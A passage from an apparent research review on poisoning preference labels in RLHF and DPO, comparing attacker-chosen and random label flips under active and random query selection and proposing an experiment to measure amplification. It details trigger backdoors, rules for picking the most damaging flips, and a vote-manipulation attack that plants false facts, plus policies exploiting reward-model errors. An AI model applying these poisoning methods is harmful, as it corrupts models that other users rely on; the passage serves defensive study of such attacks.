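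The rate also depends heavily on the target. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 language models mention particular names after a trigger phrase. In Llama-3.1-8b, mentions of Trump rose by 47 points and mentions of immigration by less than one. The trigger also mattered: for Llama-3-8b and Tesla, replacing "What do you think?" with "energy saving mode" raised the attack's success from 6 points to 94. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of a selection rule, so both arms need the same targets, and more than one. Tests without the trigger would have missed nearly all of the poisoning's effect, since most of the poisoned models then behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

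Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average attack success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, it was low at every size. An amplification factor measured on a small model may therefore not hold for a larger one.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to some fixed alternative. It can detect a loss of quality that a count of target behaviour would miss. When Fu and colleagues made Qwen-1.5-14b mention Trump, its helpfulness win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell from 58% to 26%. But win rate can also rise after poisoning. Phi-2's went from 63% to 75% after an attack that increased the frequency of the target name, Tesla, by only 1.3 points. Judges can also be biased, and one that favours long answers would score a policy higher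 if an attack made its answers longer. Win rate can also rise while general capability falls, as has happened in online DPO.

General capability means performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. A stable score doesn't rule out an attack, since most attackers would want the model to stay useful. The score mainly helps interpret the other measures. If the active arm produces more harmful answers and its capability has also collapsed, the attacker may have broken the model instead of steering it.

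### Choosing which labels to flip

No experiment provides these measurements for active selection, but several compare label flips that an attacker chose with random flips. These comparisons give some idea of how much the damage from a flip varies from pair to pair. An active rule might happen to select more of the pairs where a flip does more damage.

The comparison between chosen and random flips covers only potency, because the attacker, not the learner, chose the pairs. The developer had already collected the dataset, so exposure was the same in both conditions and no false label could change a later query. The honest labels were also the same, apart from those the attacker flipped. Active selection would change the honest labels too, and these largely determine how far a flip can move the model. The ratio of chosen to random flips is therefore neither an estimate of the amplification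 factor nor an upper limit on it.

#### Longer answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a LLaMA-7B policy write longer answers, which cost more where users pay by length. Their attack, RankPoison, chooses its flips in three steps:

1. Keep the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response.
2. Of these, keep the ones that a clean reward model scores most nearly equally, up to a quarter of the whole dataset.
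3. Flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The second step is close to a near-tie rule, and the third favours pairs whose responses differ a lot in one direction. An active rule could well pick similar pairs independently. Wang and colleagues compared their method with flipping 5% at random, but they drew the random flips only from pairs that had passed the first step. Flips drawn from the whole dataset would have partly cancelled, because some would have favoured shorter answers.

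| Measure | Clean | Random flips | Chosen flips | Ratio of the rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer response | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% | 1.9 |
| Average length of the policy's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 2.2 |
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | About 50% | 57.1% | 73.1% | 3.3 |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 0.4 |

A single experiment thus gives ratios from 0.4 to 3.3. The ratio in the third row also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues list the baseline as zero, because a model never writes longer answers than itself, and this would make the ratio 1.3. But a second clean policy would write the longer answer about half the time, or a little less if some answers tie, so 50% is a fairer baseline. A second clean run would give the correct one.

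The last row shows a side effect. Random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, even though the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only 0.06 points. The chosen flips lowered that accuracy by almost a full point but did less damage to the policy. Ranking the two attacks by the reward model's safety accuracy would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues found that choosing which preference labels to flip had no advantage over flipping labels at random when 1% of the data was poisoned, but did have one at 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

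#### Harmful answers in DPO

RankPoison selects near-ties, while Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the pairs with the largest gap in a clean policy's implied scores. Their choice of pairs is closer to that of a query rule that favors large predicted gaps. Their abstract reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for DPO, while at least 4% was needed for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both figures are for backdoors with a trigger in the prompt, and the PPO figure comes from earlier work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr.

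The contrast combines a difference in training method with a difference in how the flipped pairs were selected. DPO needed only 0.5% poisoning when the flips were chosen, but 4–5% when they were random, as in PPO. When Pathmanathan and colleagues trained both kinds of model on data with 10% random poisoning, the results were similar. In the earlier PPO work, choosing pairs by their reward gap had not made the attack more efficient. Selection therefore gave a large advantage in DPO and none in PPO, so a ratio measured with one training method may not apply to the other.

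They scored the answers of Llama 2 7B with a clean reward model as well as with GPT-4. The effect here is how much the trigger worsens the answer on the clean model's scale, after five passes through the data:

| Share poisoned | Random | Chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 31 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 8.2 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 1.4 |

The ratio of 31 means very little because the random arm's score of 0.08 at 0.5% poisoning is within the noise. The same arm scored 0.34 with only 0.1% poisoned. At high poisoning rates, adding more chosen flips had little further effect, while the random flips were catching up. The ratio of labels needed for the same effect is steadier, but it depends on the judge. It was 8 by GPT-4's ratings but only about 4 by the clean reward model's scores, where 1% of chosen flips matched 4% of random ones.

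Flipping lopsided pairs may be effective here because they contrast a clearly harmful answer with a clearly harmless one. A randomly chosen pair often has no very harmful answer, so flipping it does little to teach the model to be harmful. If this explanation is right, the advantage is specific to the attacker's goal, and flipping lopsided pairs might work no better than flipping others for promoting a product.

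The most influential pairs also differed between models. Those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, and the top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the most influential pairs for one model will be the most influential for another.

#### Safety and chat scores

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the target and the side effects separately. They trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter reward models from Llama-3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find 32 features related to safety. They then flipped the pairs in which those features most favoured the chosen response. For comparison, they flipped pairs chosen at random and pairs chosen by reward gap.

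They tested the reward models on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Before poisoning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat.

| Flips chosen by | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
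| Safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 510 labels chosen by safety features lowered the safety score by 9 points, and flipping ten times as many lowered it by 21. The chat score barely fell. Flipping labels chosen by reward gap also made the model less safe, but with 5% of labels flipped, its chat judgements were little better than guessing. Averaging the two scores would have made this cruder attack look more effective.

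Random flips affected safety too little for the ratio of damage from chosen flips to damage from random flips to be meaningful. With random flips at 0.5% and 5%, the smaller model's safety score was slightly higher than without poisoning, which would make the ratio negative. At 1%, its score fell by 0.4 points with random flips and 12.6 with chosen ones, a ratio of about 31. For the larger model, the ratio was 61 at 0.5% and 21 at 5%. The differences in points are much easier to interpret. Chosen flips lowered the larger model's score by about 8 points more than random flips did at 0.5%, and about 19 points more at 5%.

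Shi and colleagues stopped at the reward model, so it is unknown how much less safe a policy would have become.

### From scores to behaviour

If active selection doubles the effect of a flipped preference label on the reward model, the effect on the policy could more than double or hardly change. One reason is the penalty $\beta$, which pulls the policy towards the reference model.

Take a prompt with two possible answers. The reference model gives the attacker's answer 1% of the time, and a clean reward model scores the two answers equally. Poisoning raises the score of the attacker's answer by 1 under random selection and by 2 under active selection, so the amplification factor in the reward model is 2. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by $\exp(\text{shift}/\beta)$:

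| $\beta$ | Attacker's answer, random | Attacker's answer, active | Factor in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 97% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 1.0 |

The reward models are identical in every row. With a strong penalty, the policy hardly changes and the factor stays near 2. As the penalty weakens, the factor first rises, because the policy depends exponentially on reward, and then falls toward 1 as both arms approach 100%. In log-odds the factor is 2 in every row, which is a good reason to report log-odds alongside percentages.

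Pathmanathan and colleagues saw the first part of this pattern in DPO, where a lower $\beta$ made the same poisoning more harmful. Both arms of an experiment therefore need the same $\beta$, and ideally the comparison should be repeated for more than one value.

Both the table and the minimum flip counts that Kusaka and colleagues derive assume that training reaches the optimum. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm learns only from the responses the policy writes. If the reference model almost never writes the attacker's answer, the algorithm may never reward it, however high its score. Active selection could then double the reward model's error without affecting the policy.

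Over-optimisation works in the opposite direction. It occurs when a policy keeps raising its score by exploiting errors in the reward model while the real quality of its answers falls. A small bias can matter much more among the unusually high-scoring responses that the policy searches for than among the ordinary responses in a test set.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this description. When they left out the second step of RankPoison, the filter for near-ties, the attack could flip pairs with larger differences in length. The reward model then preferred the longer response on 51.7% of test pairs instead of 50.2%, which made the rise over the clean model 1.2 times as large as with the filter. The policy's answers averaged 116 tokens instead of 86, which made their rise 2.4 times as large. The test counted only which response scored higher, while the policy responded to how much extra score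 it could get by writing more. They also found that longer reinforcement learning made the policy more vulnerable to the same poisoned reward model.

Policies can exploit errors in clean reward models too, so some over-optimisation will occur in every arm. If active selection produces a reward model with different errors, part of the difference between poisoned policies would exist without the attack. Comparing each poisoned policy with the clean run for the same selection rule removes that part, provided both have had the same amount of reinforcement learning.

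The effect can also differ between policies. Entezami and Naseh used their poisoned reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2 and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Flipping even a quarter of the hate-speech labels, about 6% of the dataset, visibly changed the distribution of scores. Scores usually fell, but the shape of the change varied with policy size. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about how current models would respond.

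Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages protects PPO from well-chosen flips. If they are right, an experiment that uses only DPO could overstate the danger of active selection for a developer who trains a separate reward model. The results on answer length are a reason for caution, because there the advantage of chosen flips grew slightly during reinforcement learning.

### Distance from the clean policy

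All the policy measures so far require someone to decide what to look for. In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues instead measure how much the poisoned policy differs from one trained on clean data. They take 100 candidate responses to each held-out prompt and compute the KL divergence between the probabilities the two policies assign to them. A value of zero means the policies assign the same probabilities to those candidates.

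This measure detects any change in behaviour on the candidates, but it doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Each arm also needs its own clean policy as the reference. The scale is roughly quadratic. In their log-linear setting, the divergence is at most half the squared distance between the two sets of parameters. Doubling a small parameter shift could therefore appear as an amplification factor of about 4, as with the loss on clean data.

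Yang and colleagues used the measure to test two defences. One removes the $K$ pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most, where $K$ is the number of flips the developer expects. The other keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither involves identifying false labels, because the possible shift depends only on $\beta$ and the difference in features.

They trained on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. When the attack concentrated on the pairs with the largest possible shifts, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with removal. This was close to the best case for removal, because removal discards the pairs that such an attack targets. Against an attack designed to reach a particular target policy, they also penalised distance from the starting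 parameters. Removal then lowered the divergence by 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118.

At flip shares below 20%, the defences could do more harm than the attack. Removing pairs discards honest labels, and the penalty limits how much the model learns from the rest. Most plausible attacks on a labelling workforce would be in this range. Fu and colleagues had already found little benefit from rDPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. Average attack success was 28.6 points with rDPO, 30.0 with ordinary DPO, and 22.7 with IPO, another variant. However, their attack used a trigger, so honest labels on ordinary prompts did little to counteract it.

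Removing high-impact pairs would conflict with some kinds of active selection. This defence removes the pairs with the largest feature differences, which D-optimal design tends to favour, so a developer who combined the two would discard many of the informative pairs they had selected. If the pipeline includes such a defence, the experimenter needs to apply it in all four runs, clean and poisoned, so that the effect of losing those pairs isn't counted as part of the attacker's effect.

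## What language-model experiments have and have not compared

Searches up to early December 2026 found no language-model experiment that compares a malicious annotator's effect under active and random selection, which is the comparison the amplification factor requires. Some researchers have compared active and random selection in language models using labels they treated as honest. Others have poisoned preference datasets whose pairs were already fixed.

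### Two opposite results with honest labels

Oh and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses that the annotator compares. AI judges labelled the pairs, and both arms had the same labelling budget. The judge that labelled the training pairs then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the model before DPO. They ran each selection rule three times for each of 27 combinations of task, model and judge.

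Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. Many of the differences were small, but when GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, the policy won 85% of comparisons after random selection and 66% after active selection. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating, while random selection took 9. That is a lot of extra computing when an AI judge supplies the labels cheaply, but three minutes of it would cost little compared with paying people to label the same batch.

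Melikidze and colleagues found large gains. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge decided which was better. They used each rule's dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points, and the policy's gains are averaged over four benchmarks.

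| Rule | Responses it selects | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that both look good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that looks good and one that looks bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest gap on an optimistic estimate | 12.0 | 33.9 |
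| DeltaQwen | One from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, the two rules that favor large gaps, produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. The claim that active selection can match other methods with one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. More than half of the two rules' lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. Their lead on grade-school mathematics was only 1.6 to 3.1 points.

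DeltaQwen is relevant to poisoning even though it isn't an active rule. It treats the larger model's response as better without using an annotator, so nobody can flip a label. It produced the best policy in this test, but its reward model was far worse than the one trained on random pairs. Its policies also lost much of their advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods.

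### What might explain the disagreement

The pool of candidate answers is a more likely explanation than the difference between large gaps and near-ties, which can't be the cause because the rule that Oh and colleagues tested also selects large gaps. When one policy writes all the candidates, even the widest gap may be narrow, whereas thirty models of very different sizes supply pairs in which one answer is plainly worse. Oh and colleagues also kept only the prompts with the highest entropy, while Melikidze and colleagues labelled one pair for every prompt.

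The saving also depends on what the developer trains. It was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively selected labels to match the original dataset. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection performed well once the dataset was large.

Active selection does better in studies that train only a reward model, though the best selection rule differs between them. Shen and colleagues benchmarked eight ways of choosing pairs on two datasets, using responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and existing reward models as annotators. The two versions of D-optimal design ranked responses best and varied least between runs. They also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Frequent retraining could make poisoning worse, because each retraining is another chance for a false label to change the next queries.

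Zhao and Jun tested a compromise between D-optimal and near-tie selection. Their rule queries the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{width of the confidence interval} - |\text{estimated score gap}|,$$

where the width is measured from the centre of the interval to its edge. In 50 runs on Anthropic's preference data, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods, including random selection. Pure near-tie selection was slow at first and then almost caught up, while D-optimal design started well and then stalled. A comparison at a single budget could therefore favour either of them.

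Zhao and Jun's rule saves labels by no longer querying a pair once its winner is settled. They illustrate this with $d$ pairs that share no features, where one pair has a small true gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that only reduces the widest uncertainty needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, the first method needs about 10,000 labels and theirs needs about 200.

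The same property could help an attacker, since a few early flips might settle a close pair the wrong way and end the queries about it. A second algorithm in Zhao and Jun's paper has some protection against this. After choosing its list of pairs, it collects fresh labels on all of them and fits the final model only to those, because its guarantee requires that the labels used in the fit did not influence the choice of pairs. Early false labels would still affect the list but would not enter the fit. However, this step roughly doubles the number of labels needed, and the version used in the paper's experiments skips it and fits the model to every label collected so far.

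Active selection also seems to work better when questions have correct answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained a model to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. With half the labels, selecting solutions about which an ensemble was uncertain performed as well as training on all 100,000 examples and 3.3% better than random selection. Collecting more labels can resolve uncertainty about whether a step is correct, but not about a preference on which people are evenly split.

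These differences also affect what an attacker can do. When the pool is varied and the selection rule favors large gaps, each flipped label reverses a strong contrast. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping similarly lopsided pairs was very effective against DPO. If the developer also collects fewer labels, a fixed number of flips makes up a larger share of them. Both effects may be small in the pipeline that Oh and colleagues used.

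### Collapses and weak judges

Oh and colleagues found that active selection may better preserve general capability, which they measured as average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with labels from Beaver, a safety reward model, capability changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points under random selection and by +0.06 ± 0.36 under active selection. The spread suggests that one of the three random runs lost about 30 points while the other two changed little. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the policy had learned by step 500 to return an empty answer to every test prompt, but its win rate was still above 70%.

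Active selection did not reliably prevent such collapses. Average capability fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. Two combinations collapsed under both methods.

Their choice of judges also provides a rough comparison between better and worse labels. They call the DeBERTa reward model a weak judge and the Skywork reward model a strong one, and they used both, with both selection rules, on the same three models. Averaging their figures over the three models gives these changes in capability, in points:

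| Task | Selection | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Random | −9.7 | +0.6 |
| Harmlessness | Active | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Helpfulness | Random | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness | Active | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| General instructions | Random | +1.1 | −9.8 |
| General instructions | Active | −2.1 | −6.5 |

On harmlessness, replacing the strong judge with the weak one lowered performance by about ten points under random selection and one point under active selection. Taken alone, these results suggest that active selection makes bad labels about a tenth as harmful. The same ratio is meaningless for general instructions, where the weak judge did less damage than the strong one. A few collapsed runs produce most of the large numbers in the table. The judges also differ in more than accuracy, and neither was set up to steer the policy towards a target.

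### Biased judges

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by explaining how active selection can expose errors that cancel out in a random sample. Let $\delta$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the human population's, and let $X$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The bias that reaches the reward model depends on the average of $\delta X$ over the selected pairs. This average can be zero over the whole pool even if the judge is wrong about every pair.

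Suppose the first response is always longer by the same amount, and the pool contains equal numbers of hard and easy pairs. The judge favours the longer response 10 percentage points too often on hard pairs and 10 points too rarely on easy pairs. In a random sample, these errors cancel. If an active rule takes 90% of its pairs from the hard group, the average error is 8 points in favour of length. Checking the judge against human labels on a random sample would not reveal this bias.

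Du and colleagues tested several rules on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with labels from 17 AI judges and a smaller number from people. They scored each reward model by its regret, a measure of how far the policy it implies differs from the one implied by human preferences. Lower is better:

| Labels collected | Regret (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the shared starting data | 8.9 |
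| Human and judge labels, random selection | 4.9 |
| Human and judge labels, near-tie selection | 13.4 |
| Human and judge labels, D-optimal selection | 2.5 |
| Human labels only | 18.3 |

Near-tie selection left the reward model worse than it was before any new labels arrived, while D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection. These results are consistent with some active rules amplifying judges' errors and others reducing them, but they don't establish it, because every selection rule used the biased judges and none had a clean run for comparison. Near-tie selection may instead have gathered less useful pairs. Poor results also don't require bias. The model trained without any judge labels (last row) did worst, presumably because it had only 32 to 512 new human labels. Du and colleagues also calculated the policy from the reward model with a formula instead of training one.

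Du and colleagues' own rule avoids pairs on which the judge's bias is hard to distinguish from human preferences. It reduced regret by a further 19% compared with D-optimal selection. The rule needs earlier comparisons labelled by both people and judges to estimate how the judges err, and Du and colleagues used 8,575. In a simulation with little such history, the rule did worse than a simpler one. A malicious annotator who answers honestly at first would leave no useful history.

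### Attacks on learners that choose their own comparisons

Research on deliberate attacks against online learners so far consists mainly of theory and small simulations. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that makes an online learner settle on a poor policy of the attacker's choice with little tampering. It also proposes a defence and proves that the defence withstands any attacker within a given budget. The paper's simulations support both results but don't compare selection rules on a language model.

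In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) studied a learner that chooses one of nine actions in each round. An annotator compares the outcome with a fixed reference, and an adversary may flip the answer. The learner's current policy determines what the annotator sees, so this is a form of active selection. Following Di and colleagues, Ni and Lai defend the learner by giving less weight to labels from uncertain comparisons.

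With 20 flips in 6,000 rounds, the defence had regret of about 2,650, compared with about 5,400 for a robust learner that weighted all labels equally. Caution adds to the regret of both, so an ordinary learner that ignored the possibility of attack sometimes had lower regret than either. With 80 flips, however, the true reward parameters fell outside the ordinary learner's confidence set in every trial.

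Ni and Lai tested both honest and malicious labels by varying the number of flips from 0 to 80, but they had no random-selection arm. Their learner also maximises the average of the worst fifth of outcomes instead of the overall average, which makes the corruption term in their regret bound five times larger. Any measurement of the effect of selection would have to separate out this amplification, which comes from the learner's objective.

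In products that learn from users' votes, the attacker may select the queries. *LLM Hypnosis* describes an attack by a single user with no special access. The user writes prompts to which the model sometimes gives the desired false answer, then upvotes that answer and downvotes the others. Training on these votes can insert invented facts into the model, which may then repeat them to other users. A selection rule that ignored what users chose to vote on would remove some of the attacker's power, but no experiment has compared the attack under different selection rules.

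### The empty combination

The table lists the main experiments and some of the poisoning work on fixed datasets. "Wrong labels" means the researchers introduced errors or deliberately used error-prone judges.

| Study | Active arm | Random arm | Wrong labels | Malicious labels | Language model | Policy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Weak and strong judges | No | Yes | Yes |
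| Melikidze and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Features only | No |
| Zhao and Jun | Yes | Yes | No | No | Features only | No |
| Duan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Biased judges | No | Features only | Calculated |
| Uy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Simulated robot |
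| Ni and Lai | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Small simulation |
| Yang and colleagues (online attack) | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes | No | Simulation |
| *LLM Hypnosis* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Fixed dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | No | Fixed dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* | No | Fixed dataset | Yes | Yes | Features only | Simple policy |

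No row combines malicious labels with both an active and a random arm, even counting experiments that didn't use a language model. Miller and colleagues' attack on digit classifiers came close, but its labels were honest.

Combining rows can't give the amplification factor, because it depends on how label flips and active selection interact. Wang and colleagues provide the effect of flips on a fixed dataset, and Oh and colleagues provide the effect of active selection. But a selection rule that has no effect on honest training could still double or halve the harm from each flip.

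### Why the gap persists

Active-selection and poisoning studies use different random baselines. Active-selection studies compare against a random choice of pairs to label, without varying the poisoning. Poisoning studies usually compare against a random choice of labels to flip in a dataset the developer has already collected, so the choice of pairs is fixed.

Poisoning studies that attack a finished dataset need only its recorded labels. Active-selection studies need an annotator who can label any pair on request, and researchers usually substitute a reward model or an AI judge. Treating its answers as the truth makes the experiment affordable but leaves out the possibility that an annotator lies. Active-selection studies report accuracy or win rate, while poisoning studies report the attacker's success.

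Work on defences is similarly divided. The literature review in Yang and colleagues' paper on robust DPO describes defences against adversaries for online learning. For fixed datasets, it mostly describes defences against random noise and changes in the data. A developer who buys labels in batches is neither learning fully online nor using a fixed dataset.

Compute is another obstacle, especially when training is unstable. The settings that Oh and colleagues report imply about 156 query cycles per run, which would take roughly 8 hours on one GPU with active selection and less than half an hour with random selection. Their Gemma-2B runs with random selection had a standard deviation of 16 points. If other runs vary as much, a standard error of 2 points requires 64 runs for each of the four conditions, or about 1,000 GPU-hours for one model, one attack and one number of flips. In Oh and colleagues'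 more stable settings, the standard deviation was below 1 point, so three runs per condition would be enough.

The lack of a result on reward models is harder to justify by the compute required. Shen and colleagues train a small network on fixed features from a language model, and retraining it on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes. Adding a malicious annotator to such an experiment would take little compute, though it wouldn't show how a trained policy responds.

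## How to run the missing experiment

A laboratory could measure the amplification factor for a simple reward model in a few days on CPUs, then use its GPU time to check whether the result holds for a trained policy. The proposed protocol below combines parts that other researchers have tested separately, and its numbers of labels, batches and flips are suggestions.

### Four arms from one seed

The core experiment trains four models that differ only in whether the developer chooses pairs randomly or actively and whether an attacker flips some of the labels. One random seed sets everything else for all four: the split into training and test data, the starting labels, the honest label of every pair and the model's initial weights. Each use of randomness should have its own stream of random numbers. With a single stream, one extra draw during active selection would change every later draw,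 and the models would no longer share the same honest labels.

Shen and colleagues drew 500 new prompts in every round. A fixed pool is less realistic, but it lets the laboratory collect every honest label once and reuse it in all arms. A strong reward model can act as the annotator. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated annotators by multiplying the score gap between two responses by a constant and turning the result into a probability with the logistic function. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. The laboratory should use the same rate of honest error in every arm.

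They also found that two randomly drawn responses from one model had scores about as close, on average, as the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. With such a pool, a near-tie rule may differ little from random selection. Using responses from several models of different quality would widen the gaps. Before starting, the laboratory should compare the score gaps of the pairs each rule selects.

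In this design, the attacker wants the model to favour responses that mention a fictional brand. The laboratory adds the brand to one response in a fifth of the pairs without making that response better or worse. To test a trained reward model, it prepares eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and exactly one of the eight responses mentions the brand. The attack success rate is the share of prompts for which the branded response scores highest, which would be about 12.5% if the brand had no effect on the scores. Zhao and Jun ran a similar best-of-eight test of response quality, generating the responses once and reusing them for every method and seed.

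| Part of the design | Suggested setting |
|---|---|
| Pool | 20,000 pairs, the same in every arm |
| Starting labels | 100 honest labels on randomly drawn pairs |
| Queries | 40 batches of 50 pairs |
| Flipped labels | 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 |
| Selection rules | Random, near-tie and D-optimal |
| Attackers | Random flips and chosen flips |
| Seeds | 100 |

Ten flips means one flip in every fourth batch, and 80 means two in every batch. Each seed needs 3 clean runs and 24 corrupted ones, so 100 seeds need 2,700 runs. The four doses give a dose–response curve for each rule. A pilot on separate seeds should confirm that the success rate stays well below 100% at the highest dose.

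### Selection rules and attackers

Only one of the two active rules should seek near-ties, because the influence calculations give different predictions for the two kinds of rule. Shen and colleagues' "past-aware" version of D-optimal design is a good choice for the other. It accounts for the information in existing labels when it scores a new batch, so it doesn't keep choosing queries that cover the same directions. For a developer who trains with DPO, a large-gap rule is more relevant, since such rules produced the better policies in Melikidze and colleagues' tests.

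The random attacker flips the labels of randomly chosen pairs in which the brand lost, so that the flips don't cancel out. If a batch has no such pair, the flip carries over to the next batch.

The other attacker chooses the most useful labels in each batch. Let $t$ be the average difference in features between branded and unbranded responses. In the notation of the influence calculations, flipping a label raises the brand's score advantage by approximately

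$$-o\, t^\top H^{-1} \Delta\psi,$$

with $H$ computed from the labels collected so far. The attacker flips the labels with the largest values. This requires no retraining because, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves, a flip shifts the gradient of a linear reward model by a fixed amount.

A real annotator wouldn't see the feature vectors, so this attacker is unrealistically strong. An attacker who wanted only to cause damage could use Yang and colleagues' impact score, $\beta$ times the length of $\Delta\psi$. Whatever the method, the attacker should see one batch at a time in both arms.

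### Three controls

#### Matching exposure

An experiment that fixes the number of flipped labels can't show any difference in exposure. It can measure that difference if the annotator instead lies about every pair in which the brand would have lost.

1. Run the random arm with this annotator and record how many false labels it has acquired after each batch.
2. Run the active arm in the same way. With equal totals of labels, the ratio of the two counts is the exposure ratio.
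3. Run the active arm again, but allow no more false labels after each batch than the random arm had by then. Use honest labels for the rest.
4. Subtract each rule's clean success rate and compare the rises in steps 1 and 3.

If the active arm acquires fewer false labels than the random arm, the cap applies to the random arm instead. Once the counts match, any remaining difference comes from potency or feedback. Repeating step 3 on a frozen list of queries removes feedback, so any difference that remains comes from potency.

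Unlike Uy's control, a cap keeps the counts close in each seed and throughout the run. The random arm's count from the same seed can serve as the cap, since that count depends only on which pairs were drawn.

#### Replaying the clean queries

The replay arm keeps the queries fixed while the labels change.

1. Run the active arm with honest labels and save its queries in order.
2. Train a new model on the saved list, batch by batch, without applying the selection rule.
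3. Let the attacker flip labels on the same schedule as in the live run.
4. Subtract the replay arm's attack success rate from the live arm's.

Both arms have the same clean run, so the difference between them is the feedback effect. When the attacker chooses which labels to flip, this effect includes the attacker's response to the new queries, which may offer better targets.

Two tests can catch programming errors. A replay without flips must reproduce the clean run exactly, and under random selection, the live and replayed versions of a corrupted run must be identical. Uy similarly required the first 21 checkpoints of the extended run to match the original when extending an experiment to a larger budget.

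The laboratory can also reverse the replay by giving honest labels to all the queries from a corrupted live run. If the resulting model is less accurate than the model from the clean run, the attack did part of its damage by making the developer spend money on labels that are less useful.

#### Shuffling the order of the flips

A third control tests whether early flips do more harm than late ones.

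1. Run the active arm with 40 random flips, all in the first ten batches.
2. Shuffle the schedule so that the 40 flips fall at random among the 40 batches, and run it again.
3. Repeat both schedules in the replay arm.

The replay runs are necessary because early flips also affect different pairs, which a cruder model selected. If the early schedule does more harm in the live arm but not in the replay arm, the extra harm comes from redirected queries. If it does more harm in both, the pairs labelled early are more sensitive.

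Refitting a linear reward model to all its labels gives the same result whatever their order. A model that the developer updates continuously may also depend on the order in which it trains on the labels, and the replay runs would then include that effect. Repeating the early schedule without the 100 honest starting labels would also be useful, since a developer may not have any labels from a trusted source.

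### Estimating the effect

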